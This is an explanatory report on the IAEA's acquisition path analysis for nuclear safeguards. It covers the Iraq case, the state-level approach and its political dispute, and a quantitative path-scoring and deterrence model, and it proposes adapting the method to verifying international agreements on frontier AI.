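# Acquisition path analysis: adapting the IAEA's method for mapping routes to weapons material to dangerous AI capability

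## Nuclear safeguards, AI agreements and the idea of mapping paths

Acquisition path analysis is a method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses to plan its inspections. Analysts list the technically plausible sequences of steps by which a given state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon, judge how long each would take, and direct inspectors to the steps where they could catch the state. They do not consider whether the state wants to build a weapon. In recent years researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence, several modelled on the IAEA. Inspectors under such an agreement would face a similar planning problem, because a state that has promised not to build something can usually build it in more than one way, and inspectors cannot watch everything.

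### What nuclear safeguards check

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify that states keep their nuclear promises. The IAEA applies them in 192 states, according to Kristine Madden, an IAEA evaluator, in *Viewpoint*. The broadest agreement is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which states without nuclear weapons sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists three aims for safeguards in these states: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The IAEA offers "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and counts on the risk of early detection to deter states from violating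 their agreements.

Safeguards inspectors measure nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and inspectors must be able to notice a theft of that size. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. At 20 per cent enrichment, the lowest level that counts as "high", that means 125 kg of uranium in all. These figures are not critical masses, because they allow for losses in processing. The amount is larger for less usable material, such as natural uranium, for which it is ten tonnes.

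Neither highly enriched uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in a form ready for use. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, most often in centrifuges that spin uranium gas so that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. A state can obtain the starting material, the plant or the finished product openly or secretly, at home or from abroad, so there are many more than two paths to weapons material.

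### Iraq and the problem of completeness

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors focused mainly on what states had declared. Iraq showed how much this could miss. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by the leader of an inspection team after the Gulf War, reports that these took up little more than a quarter of the site.

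In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable material and the plants for producing it, and sent the IAEA to inspect. The first team soon found most of the nuclear fuel Iraq had previously declared, some of it in pits on farmland where the Iraqis had buried it during the bombing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed an electrical supply too large for such a factory. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha and taking them away. The second team followed the discs from camp to camp and finally photographed them on a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically.

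In July Iraq admitted working on three enrichment methods and on plutonium separation. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, close to forty significant quantities by today's definition. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, large amounts of highly enriched uranium were expected in the mid-1990s.

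So most of the declared fuel was still there, but the declaration was badly misleading. Safeguards specialists call a declaration correct if what it lists is really there, in the stated amounts and uses, and complete if it lists everything the state had to declare. Inspectors could not have found Tarmiya by checking whether the declaration was correct at Tuwaitha.

The main problem was that inspectors lacked information and access and were not used to looking at the country as a whole. The law was less of a problem, because a comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it. A member of the IAEA Board noted in 1991 that Iraq should have declared the hidden activities under its existing agreement. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a reform meant to let it verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.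 In 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it.

How well the reform worked is hard to judge from outside. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, though every programme ended or came to light before it produced a weapon. Baker found no known major failure for comprehensive agreements with the additional protocol, but few attempts are known, and the count would miss any violation that nobody has discovered. Baker also reports that inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, as they did in Iraq.

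Inspectors can check correctness by comparing a list with what they find, but to check completeness they must look for things that aren't on any list. They can't search a whole country at random, so they reason backwards from the product. Making plutonium metal requires a conversion workshop and separated plutonium, and separating plutonium requires spent fuel and a shielded plant. Each of these leaves some trace, whether in imports, power use or particles on a cloth. Recognising a trace can depend on knowing the process behind it. Tarmiya's electricity supply meant little to anyone thinking about transformers, but veterans of the wartime American calutron programme saw its significance when they studied the photographs.

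The IAEA defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps that a state could follow to obtain one significant quantity of material, in metal form, suitable for a weapon. In one example from its glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it secretly at a declared plant, and converts the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. A path may therefore combine declared and undeclared sites, and an inspectorate organised facility by facility could easily miss such a path. The IAEA analyses acquisition paths for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Where an agreement covers only certain items or facilities, it uses the narrower diversion path analysis, which covers only how a state could divert or misuse those items.

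Path analysis now feeds into the state-level approach, the IAEA's inspection plan tailored to a single country. Some governments wanted to know how this tailoring would affect them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) clarified that the approach creates no new rights or duties for the IAEA or the country.

Iraq's case also shows that a list of paths should include methods that make no commercial sense. Iraq pursued electromagnetic separation, which the United States had dropped decades earlier, and some commentators called the effort obsolete. Thorne thought this missed the point, because a state that does not care about cost can revive a method that a commercial plant would never use.

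### What an AI agreement would have to watch

The most capable AI systems are built through a physical process whose main stage, at least, is large and expensive. A developer installs many thousands of specialised chips, which perform the arithmetic of machine learning far faster than ordinary processors, in a data centre with its own heavy supply of power and cooling. During a training run, the chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The total number of arithmetic operations in the run is its training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase.

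After the main training run, the model's weights are a file that can be copied without removing the original, and anyone with a copy has the model. They can also train it further on narrower tasks, to make it follow instructions, use tools or stop refusing requests, without repeating the main run. Distillation requires even less access. A second developer collects a model's answers, often through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and trains another model on them until it acquires some of the first model's abilities. A large training run on many chips is therefore one of several ways to acquire a dangerous capability.

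Proposals for international limits still concentrate on large training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers two violations: unauthorised training above a set amount of compute and unauthorised construction of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an ideal agreement might depend on an international body approving a developer's case that its system is safe. It uses compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to define that test. Belfield adds the practical reason that governments can know the size of a planned run in advance, but often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained.

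A commentary in War on the Rocks calls monitoring training compute the most straightforward option, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require their operators to hand over logs. Belfield points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps have only one to three firms, while each item on the nuclear export-control lists has six to 59 manufacturers. The argument rests on Belfield's stated assumption that capability will keep depending on very large concentrations of chips. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument.

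### How far the transfer has gone

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" covers several different proposals. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage describes a body that would know where the largest data centres are and inspect them, to prevent chips from going missing and model weights from being stolen on a thumb drive. Belfield would pair such an agency with an "NPT for AI", under which only states that accept its checks could import the best chips.

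*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to the comparison between nuclear safeguards and AI agreements on the grounds that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have nothing equivalent to count in an AI capability, and that testing a capability takes an inspector about as capable as the developer. This is a serious objection to measuring the end product, but it has less force against counting chips, which are physical objects with a location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds a political limit that applies to both fields, which is that the IAEA works by the consent of states and cannot enforce anything by itself.

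In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware. Krawec assesses how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it needs many governments or just one, who would want it, and how soon it could start, but does not address whether the world needs an agency like the IAEA for AI.

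The study examines three tools in detail, and Krawec rates an open-source database highest. The IAEA already runs one that automatically gathers news, papers and company announcements and tags them by country and facility, leaving analysts to remove the errors. An AI version would need nobody's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers ranks second because it depends on their goodwill. A hardware inventory ranks lowest because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. It would list the chips and other equipment in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities submit to the IAEA. The ranking is sensible for deciding what to build next year, but it is little help in working out what an agreement would need, and the lowest-rated tool is the closest to the material accounting on which nuclear safeguards rest.

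It is unclear whether path analysis is one of the 24 tools. The main text never names it, and Krawec refers readers to Appendix A for the full table, but the published conference paper does not include that appendix. Even if the table includes path analysis, grading the method's feasibility would not be the same as applying it.

Other AI work has borrowed ideas related to the method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. An appendix to Baker's 2023 study comes closer to path analysis by treating separately the movement of advanced chips to undeclared places, their operation there, and tampering with chips at known sites. These could serve as steps on a path, but they concern only hardware, and Baker does not join them into complete routes to a forbidden capability. *Verification methods for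 international AI agreements* examines how a state might evade each inspection method. This is close to path analysis in reverse, since it starts with the inspector's tools rather than with what the state has and could do.

The fullest attempt to apply the method beyond its original use concerns nuclear warheads. In *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) argued that state-level thinking could extend to every type of treaty verification. The team included staff from British and American weapons laboratories, and Clemens Listner and Irmgard Niemeyer of the Jülich research centre in Germany, who had helped to develop a formal version of path analysis. They reported an exercise held at Ispra, Italy, in November 2014. In the exercise, two imaginary nuclear powers had agreed to cap their total arsenals and to deploy no more than 500 warheads each,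 and participants had to find ways for one of them to cheat.

On one path, the state increased its deployed warheads from 500 to 660 without a secret factory, by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft. The treaty allowed both the warheads and the aircraft while they stayed in reserve, so an inspector who checked each inventory separately would have found nothing wrong.

The exercise also showed that the nuclear-material version relies on assumptions that did not hold here. There was no agreed significant quantity. A few warheads over the limit might not alter the balance between the two states, yet a single extra one could be a sign of cheating on a larger scale, so Allen and colleagues suggested defining one quantity for detection and another for strategic importance. Time was also ambiguous, because a cheating state might prefer a fast path in a crisis and a slow,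 stealthy one in calmer years. The hardest problem was that a state with a lawful weapons industry does many things every day that would be alarming in a state without one, so permitted work can hide forbidden work. An AI agreement among countries that already have big data centres would resemble this case more than ordinary non-proliferation. Allen and colleagues still found the method useful before anyone had settled on inspection techniques, because it shows where a technique would help most and therefore what engineers should try to build.

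Nobody appears to have published a full acquisition path analysis for AI, which would define an end point, map the steps leading to it, combine those steps into paths for a particular state and rank the paths. In the following sections, the nuclear method, the mathematics for ranking paths and the individual facts about chips, weights, data and people come from published work. The AI end points, the map, the paths and the scores for an invented state are new. They illustrate the method and are not findings about any real country.

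## How the IAEA identifies a state's paths to weapons material

In the 1980s, before the IAEA began to plan for states as a whole, its staff worked out the paths by which a state could divert material from each type of nuclear facility, and how long it would then need to make the material usable in a weapon. They turned the results into the Safeguards Criteria, a manual that told inspectors what to do at each type of facility and how often. If material could go into a weapon with little further work, as separated plutonium could, inspectors aimed to detect its diversion within a month. They had three months if the same material was still inside irradiated fuel, and a year if the material would first need enrichment or time in a reactor.

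The manual listed the inspectors' tasks but not the reasons for them, and the IAEA admitted to its Board in 2014 that inspectors had come to concentrate on completing the list. It was also based on the cautious assumption that any state might already have everything it needed to process stolen material, so a country with one small reactor and little chemical industry got the same treatment at that reactor as a major nuclear power would have. In acquisition path analysis, analysts instead assess what each state can do.

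### Gathering information and drawing the paths

Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, set out the four steps that IAEA staff follow under an internal guide:

1. They collect information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear capabilities and infrastructure.
2. They identify the technically plausible paths and draw them as a diagram.
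3. They assess each path step, looking at the state's technical capabilities and at what it could do.
4. They estimate how long the state would need to complete each path.

A state evaluation group does this work. The IAEA has one for every state with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads each group, which is made up of safeguards staff who know the relevant technology. The same group later writes the inspection plan and evaluates what inspectors find. This keeps knowledge of a country in one place, but a group that misjudges a state at the start will interpret later evidence in light of that mistake. Several levels of management and a committee review each plan, partly to catch such errors.

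Most of the information comes from the states themselves. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports, compared with about 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear-related goods. Analysts check these records against each other and against outside sources. For example, they compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use the metal as shielding.

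The group can use accounting reports to identify where a path could start, but the reports contain little about whether the state could finish it. To judge that, the group looks at scientific publications, imports of equipment and joint research that other states have reported, and considers whether local industry could build enrichment or reprocessing equipment without help.

To turn this evidence into paths, the group uses the physical model, a catalogue of the known processes for making weapons material. It lists what each process requires and the indicators that might reveal it, such as special equipment, unusual purchases or emissions. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* describes the model as a key to the path analysis. An analyst can start from a process and look up its indicators, or start from a suspicious purchase and look up which processes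 would need it. The catalogue also helps the group consider processes the state hasn't declared. Paths drawn only from Iraq's declared facilities, for example, would have left out calutrons.

### A path through a research reactor

The IAEA illustrated the method for its Board with a state that has declared a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The state has declared no plant for separating plutonium, but it could still obtain plutonium in four steps.

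The state would first remove some of the declared uranium from the conversion plant. In a secret workshop, it would make the uranium into targets, pieces shaped to go into a reactor. It would then place the targets in the research reactor alongside the normal fuel, where some of the uranium would become plutonium. Finally, it would dissolve the targets in a secret reprocessing plant and extract the plutonium. For each step, the IAEA sets a technical objective, or detection goal, which serves one of the three general aims of a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

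| Path step | Place | Technical objective | General aim: to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert uranium | Declared conversion plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Diversion of declared material |
| Make targets | Undeclared workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Irradiate targets | Declared research reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Undeclared production at declared sites |
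| Extract plutonium | Undeclared plant | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |

Inspectors might find a small shortfall of nuclear material at the conversion plant and attribute it to measurement error. They could also count every declared fuel element at the reactor and still miss the targets, which were never entered in the accounts. The shortfall becomes more worrying when someone connects it with a reactor that runs longer than its research programme requires.

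The example stops at separated plutonium, one step before the plutonium metal that completes an acquisition path under the IAEA's definition. The analysis covers only nuclear material, not the design or assembly of a bomb.

The IAEA has also shown how it would match inspection measures to a path. In its example, a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it in a shielded room at a declared research reactor and makes plutonium metal at a secret site. For the first step, inspectors check the fuel accounts and visit the reactor. For the second, they inspect the shielded room and compare it with the design the state submitted. For the third, they have no known building to enter, so analysts rely on published information and, if the state has accepted an additional protocol, on the wider access it allows. A state planning to cheat would know that the measures become less direct as the path moves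 away from declared sites.

### How long a path would take

The analysis needs a time limit because almost any industrial country could build almost any nuclear plant given enough decades. Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System* reports that the IAEA counts a path as technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years.

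More recently, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sorted paths into three bands: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). The last band suggests that analysts now record at least some paths that the old cut-off would have excluded. Inspectors still verify paths more often and more thoroughly when they are shorter or involve more sensitive material.

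These estimates are important but hard to make. For an undeclared plant, analysts must judge how long a state would take to build something it may never have built before, at an unknown location and perhaps with hidden foreign help. After reviewing proposed methods and the historical evidence, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) found that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and prone to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. If analysts overestimate the time, inspectors may neglect a path that the state could finish quickly, and if they underestimate it, inspectors waste effort on a path that is barely feasible.

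The IAEA has since tried to make the estimates more uniform. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. The IAEA now also has a common way to estimate how quickly a state could misuse a declared facility, based on the facility's technical features.

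Two groups with the same facts should therefore arrive at similar times. The IAEA reports that the new procedure gives consistent and reproducible results. This helps it treat states equally, but it does not show that the times are right. If the standard time for some process is too long, every group will now make the same mistake, whereas earlier errors might have varied from country to country. The times are also hard to check against past cases, because few states have tried to build a secret plant and those that did had no reason to keep to a typical schedule.

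### Which states receive which analysis

Nearly all states with safeguards agreements have comprehensive ones, so the IAEA conducts acquisition path analysis for them. For the remaining eight, it conducts the narrower diversion path analysis. Three of these, India, Israel and Pakistan, have item-specific agreements, which cover particular materials, equipment or facilities. The other five are the nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). They have voluntary offer agreements, under which each state offers a list of civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to safeguard.

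The difference is easiest to see at a research reactor. The IAEA's example of a reactor under an item-specific agreement has four diversion paths. The state could take fresh fuel, fuel from the core or spent fuel, or it could secretly irradiate targets. Inspectors would try to detect each of these. They would have no technical objective for finding the secret plant where the state reprocessed the targets, although under a comprehensive agreement that plant would be a step on the path. At an enrichment plant under a voluntary offer agreement, inspectors would look for the removal of uranium gas going into the plant, enriched and depleted gas coming out, and gas still in process.

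The IAEA can use diversion path analysis to check whether a state has kept safeguarded items in their permitted use, but learns little from it about what else the state could make. This limitation is minor in countries that already have nuclear weapons, but it would matter more in an AI agreement whose main parties already had the technology it restricted.

### Setting priorities without judging intentions

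A state with a large nuclear industry has far more path steps than inspectors can cover equally. The IAEA therefore prioritizes each technical objective based on how capable the state is of following the path, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how well inspectors could detect the step, and how many paths the objective covers. Bytchkov and Cooley add the length of the path and the quantity of material. The IAEA gave its Board no weights for combining these factors, though outside researchers have proposed formulas for ranking paths.

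Counting the paths that an objective covers directs inspectors to bottlenecks. Plutonium from spent fuel and plutonium from secret targets both must go through reprocessing, so one good method of detecting undeclared reprocessing would help on every such path. Considering how well inspectors can detect a step is more awkward, because their effort achieves more on steps they can detect easily, but a state that wants to cheat will prefer the steps that are hardest to detect.

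The IAEA also uses six state-specific factors when it plans and carries out inspections:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion that the IAEA has drawn about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that keeps account of nuclear material, such as whether it has its own measuring equipment;
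- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate, including whether reports arrive on time and inspectors get visas;
- the IAEA's practical experience in the state, which can include anything from power cuts to unresolved discrepancies.

The second factor supplies most of the information for the path analysis. The last four mainly affect how inspectors work and how much they need to do. For example, a state that files reports late may face more inspections, even though the delay gives it no new path to a bomb.

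The IAEA excludes political considerations from the six factors and does not judge a state's intentions in the path analysis. This rule makes practical sense because evidence of intentions comes largely from intelligence services, governments can change their minds well within five years, and few states would welcome inspectors who had officially classed them as suspects. A state can at least use facts to dispute a claim about its chemical industry. The drawback is that inspectors must spend time in capable countries that show no interest in nuclear weapons.

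A state's past still matters under the rule. If a state has an additional protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It reviews this conclusion every year, and the result affects how thoroughly inspectors cover the state's paths. The conclusion rests on evidence about conduct rather than guesses about motives, but it can still lead the IAEA to treat two states with the same capabilities differently.

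### From objectives to inspections

From 2019 to 2023, the IAEA ran the State-Level Approach Improvement Project to make its path analyses and the resulting plans more consistent. It finalised the new internal procedure in 2024. In *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, IAEA officials Renis and Aparo linked such work to the need to treat states without discrimination.

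Under this procedure, the state evaluation group first sets a coverage goal for each path, which is how strongly safeguards must cover the path as a whole. A short path that involves separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing gets a higher goal than a long path that starts from less sensitive material. The group then sets performance targets for the technical objectives on the path, so that the targets together meet the coverage goal. Finally, it selects measures to meet those targets and decides on their frequency and intensity. At a declared facility, frequency is the number of inspections in a year and intensity is how much inspectors do on each visit. The group records these decisions in the state-level approach and schedules the work in an annual plan.

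The group can watch some steps more closely than others. On the research-reactor path, it might set a high goal for detecting misuse of the reactor, where inspectors have access, and a lower one for finding the workshop that makes the targets. A single visit to the reactor can also serve several objectives, since inspectors can check the spent fuel and look for signs of undeclared targets on the same day. Groups are expected to use such overlaps, and to consider how close facilities are to one another, to keep the number of visits down.

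Targets are harder to set for undeclared steps, because inspectors cannot schedule regular visits to a plant they do not know about. The IAEA combines visits under the additional protocol with work at headquarters, where analysts study published information and reassess at set intervals whether the state could develop enrichment, reactors or reprocessing. In *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, Arno (2022) noted that IAEA presentations expressed these targets as how often to carry out particular analyses and, where possible, field visits. Arno, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, used several fictional states to show how analysts might choose the frequency, depth and focus of this work.

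A frequency measures effort, which here is only loosely linked to success. For declared material, the old manual set detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which statisticians can relate to the number of items an inspector measures. Nobody can similarly calculate how much more likely the IAEA is to find an undeclared plant if its analysts review a country twice as often. The IAEA can therefore meet every target in a state-level approach without knowing its chance of finding such a plant.

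The project also produced a software tool, Pathfinder. According to Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, a group uses it to carry out the path analysis, apply the coverage goals in a standard way and assign the performance targets. It then calculates the minimum frequencies and intensities needed to meet those targets. IAEA staff had wanted such software for years. Nakao and colleagues proposed it in 2014, along with clearer forms for assessing path steps. Kim and colleagues described replacing human judgement with algorithms as contentious, but Pathfinder replaces only part of that judgement. People still have to assess what a state can do, and the calculated minimums are only as reliable as those assessments.

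By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had used the refined method to write or update plans for 45 states, all of which have an additional protocol and the broader conclusion. It started with these states, where it already has the most access and the fewest doubts, and is still adapting the method for other states with comprehensive agreements. Many more states have a plan if plans of any kind are counted. Bytchkov and Cooley found 132 at the end of 2019, out of 183 states where the IAEA was applying safeguards.

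The effect on fieldwork has been small. In almost all states, the expected average number of field activities stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The IAEA notes that this matched its need to stay within existing resources. The published figures do not show whether the older plans were already close to the right level or the budget limited how ambitious the new targets could be.

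### The dispute over tailored safeguards

Two countries with identical reactors could expect much the same inspections under the old manual, but the IAEA may inspect them differently under state-level approaches. From 2012 to 2014, this caused a serious dispute among the IAEA's member states over the state-level concept, the agency's term for considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

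The idea predated 2012. The IAEA had been writing plans for individual states since 2001 and had used the term since 2004. Mayhew, who interviewed diplomats and former officials, found several reasons for the timing of the objections. In 2010 the head of the safeguards department gave a speech that made an existing practice sound new. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations, relying largely on American intelligence. Then the safeguards report presented in June 2012 included operational details, such as the use of state-specific factors, on which the Board had not been consulted. Russia accused the IAEA's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors".

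The IAEA's first attempt to explain the concept in August 2013 went badly. Senior officials contradicted each other about whether the concept differed from integrated safeguards, the existing scheme for states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA then held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and produced a much longer document, which even some critics received well.

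One objection was that tailoring would lead to discrimination. Most of the concern was about three of the state-specific factors, which were the capabilities of the national authority, cooperation with the IAEA, and the IAEA's past experience in the country. Some states thought the first would penalise developing countries, which were less likely to have a sophisticated authority. The IAEA replied that it would consider only the six factors, base them on facts, and apply the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement. Mayhew argues that the factor was meant to reduce inspections in states with a good authority, not to punish states with a weak one. But Mayhew accepts that a weak authority would mean more work for the IAEA and that, in theory, a shortage of resources could then prevent the IAEA from drawing the broader conclusion. The same procedure can therefore burden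 some states more than others, even unintentionally.

Safeguards spending was not proportional to the amount of material states held. In 2014 the 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75 per cent of all safeguarded material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget, while the 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2 per cent and accounted for more than 20 per cent. This difference helps explain why a government might care how the IAEA decides where to send its inspectors. It does not prove unfair treatment, since even a small nuclear programme needs some inspection and inspectors have less access without an additional protocol.

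Russia was more concerned about information from third parties, especially foreign intelligence services. In October 2014 its representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that member states were supposed to "simply trust" the IAEA's choice of information, and warned that the agency could become an intelligence body above governments. That August, the IAEA had told its Board that third-party information was a very small part of what it used. It said its staff checked this information, raised any concern with the state first, and had found some of it not to be credible. Mayhew points out that the IAEA had also rejected falsified information that the United States used to justify its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

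That case is good evidence that the IAEA can resist a powerful member, but outsiders cannot see how it handles most of the information it receives. Banning such information would protect states from false accusations, but the IAEA could not easily do without it, because tips often lead inspectors to undeclared sites.

The complaint about secrecy has been harder to answer. A state-level approach is an internal document, and the IAEA discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned. It has an obvious reason to withhold the rest, since a full plan would show a state which steps inspectors watched least. Writing as part of a dialogue between Russian and American experts, Bytchkov and Cooley objected that nobody outside the IAEA had assessed whether the plans were effective or efficient. They added that the results depended on each group's judgement of what a state could do and how long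 it would need to develop a missing capability. They thought very narrow objectives for each state might do more harm than good, because the results could lack objectivity and transparency. They called for comparisons between plans and for performance targets, without which nobody could evaluate how well a plan had worked.

The improvement project addressed some of these criticisms. Groups now have performance targets, standard times and common software, and the IAEA explained the new procedure to 25 members of its Board in informal consultations. But most member states still cannot check how a group applied the procedure to a particular country.

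The political dispute has continued too. The EU told the IAEA Board that it supported the state-level concept but wanted more information about it. In 2026 the Russian Mission to the UN was still demanding that the IAEA's leadership submit a comprehensive report on the concept to the Board for a decision. Experts from Russia and 12 other countries had nevertheless helped to define the model undeclared facility.

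## How paths can be scored and ranked by calculation

Bytchkov and Cooley objected that the IAEA's plans depend on what each group of analysts believes a state can do. A team at Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre, had already proposed doing more of the work by calculation. Experts would still supply the facts about a country, but a program would list the paths, rank them and work out which technical objectives would deter the state from taking any of them. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, sets out the whole model, which Listner presented at an IAEA symposium in October 2014. The German government funded the work as part of its support for the IAEA, but the model is a research proposal, not the IAEA's own procedure.

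The team wanted "differentiation without discrimination", meaning that inspectors would treat two states differently only where the facts about them differed, and anyone with the same inputs would get the same answer.

### From a network to a path score

The Jülich model represents a state's options as a network. Each node is a form of material, such as natural uranium, spent fuel or separated plutonium. An arrow, or edge, joins two nodes when some process turns one material into the other. There are four kinds of edge:

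- diversion of material from a declared facility;
- undeclared import;
- misuse of a declared facility;
- clandestine processing at a hidden site.

The research-reactor path in the previous section combines diversion, misuse and clandestine processing. Several edges can join the same two nodes, because a state might reprocess spent fuel at a declared plant or a secret one.

Analysts start from a general network based on the IAEA's physical model and adapt it to each state. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, they delete the edges for misusing one. They always keep the edges for clandestine enrichment, since any state might have a hidden plant.

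Experts then grade each edge for technical difficulty, time and cost, assuming there are no inspectors. These criteria come from a method for judging how well new reactor designs resist proliferation. A grade of 0 means the step is very attractive to the state, and 3 means it is very unattractive. The edge's weight, w, is the mean of the three grades. For example, a secret reprocessing plant graded 2 for difficulty, 2 for time and 1 for cost would have a weight of 1.67.

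A program next follows the arrows from the starting node until it reaches weapons-usable material, then goes back and tries every other branch. For each path it adds up the weights to get the path score, l:

l = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A low score means an attractive path. The program keeps every path it finds, including those with high scores, because a state might prefer a harder path that inspectors watch less closely. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical state in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept* (2015). They entered the facts in a spreadsheet, and a Python program ranked and drew the paths.

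### The condition for deterrence

So far the ranking takes no account of inspectors. The model's last stage is a game in which the state chooses either to comply or to follow one of the paths, and the inspectorate chooses a set of technical objectives. Each objective leaves some probability, β, that inspectors will fail to detect the step it covers. They miss the whole path only if they miss every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities:

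β = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ

When Allen and colleagues considered how to adapt the approach to states with nuclear weapons, they set the detection probability at zero for any activity that the state's commitments allowed. Such a step has a β of 1, so it makes the path longer without raising the chance of detection.

The model also needs a value for success. It defines the attractiveness of a path, d, as the best path's score divided by this path's score. The best path therefore has an attractiveness of 1, and a path with twice its score has 0.5. If the state completes a path undetected it gains d, and if inspectors catch it, it loses b. Its expected payoff is:

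dβ − b(1 − β)

A state that complies gets zero, if we ignore false alarms. Cheating is therefore worse than complying when dβ is less than b(1 − β), which rearranges to:

β < b / (b + d)

The right-hand side of this deterrence condition is the highest chance of going undetected that a path can offer before it becomes tempting. This limit rises if the state would lose more by being caught, and falls if the path is more attractive. Since d is 1 for the best path, a b of 1 means the state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding on that path.

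False alarms make deterrence harder because a state that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, and the accusation reduces the state's payoff by f, which is less than b. The expected payoff of complying is then −fα instead of zero, and the limit drops to (b − fα) / (b + d).

### Two paths compared

A hypothetical state has two paths, one with two steps and one with four. Every step has a weight of 1, and b is also 1.

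| | Two-step path | Four-step path |
|---|---|---|
| Path score, l | 2 | 4 |
| Attractiveness, d | 1 | 0.5 |
| Limit on non-detection, b / (b + d) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Path non-detection if each step has 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Expected payoff | 0.28 | −0.39 |
| Path non-detection if each step has 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Expected payoff | −0.02 | −0.64 |

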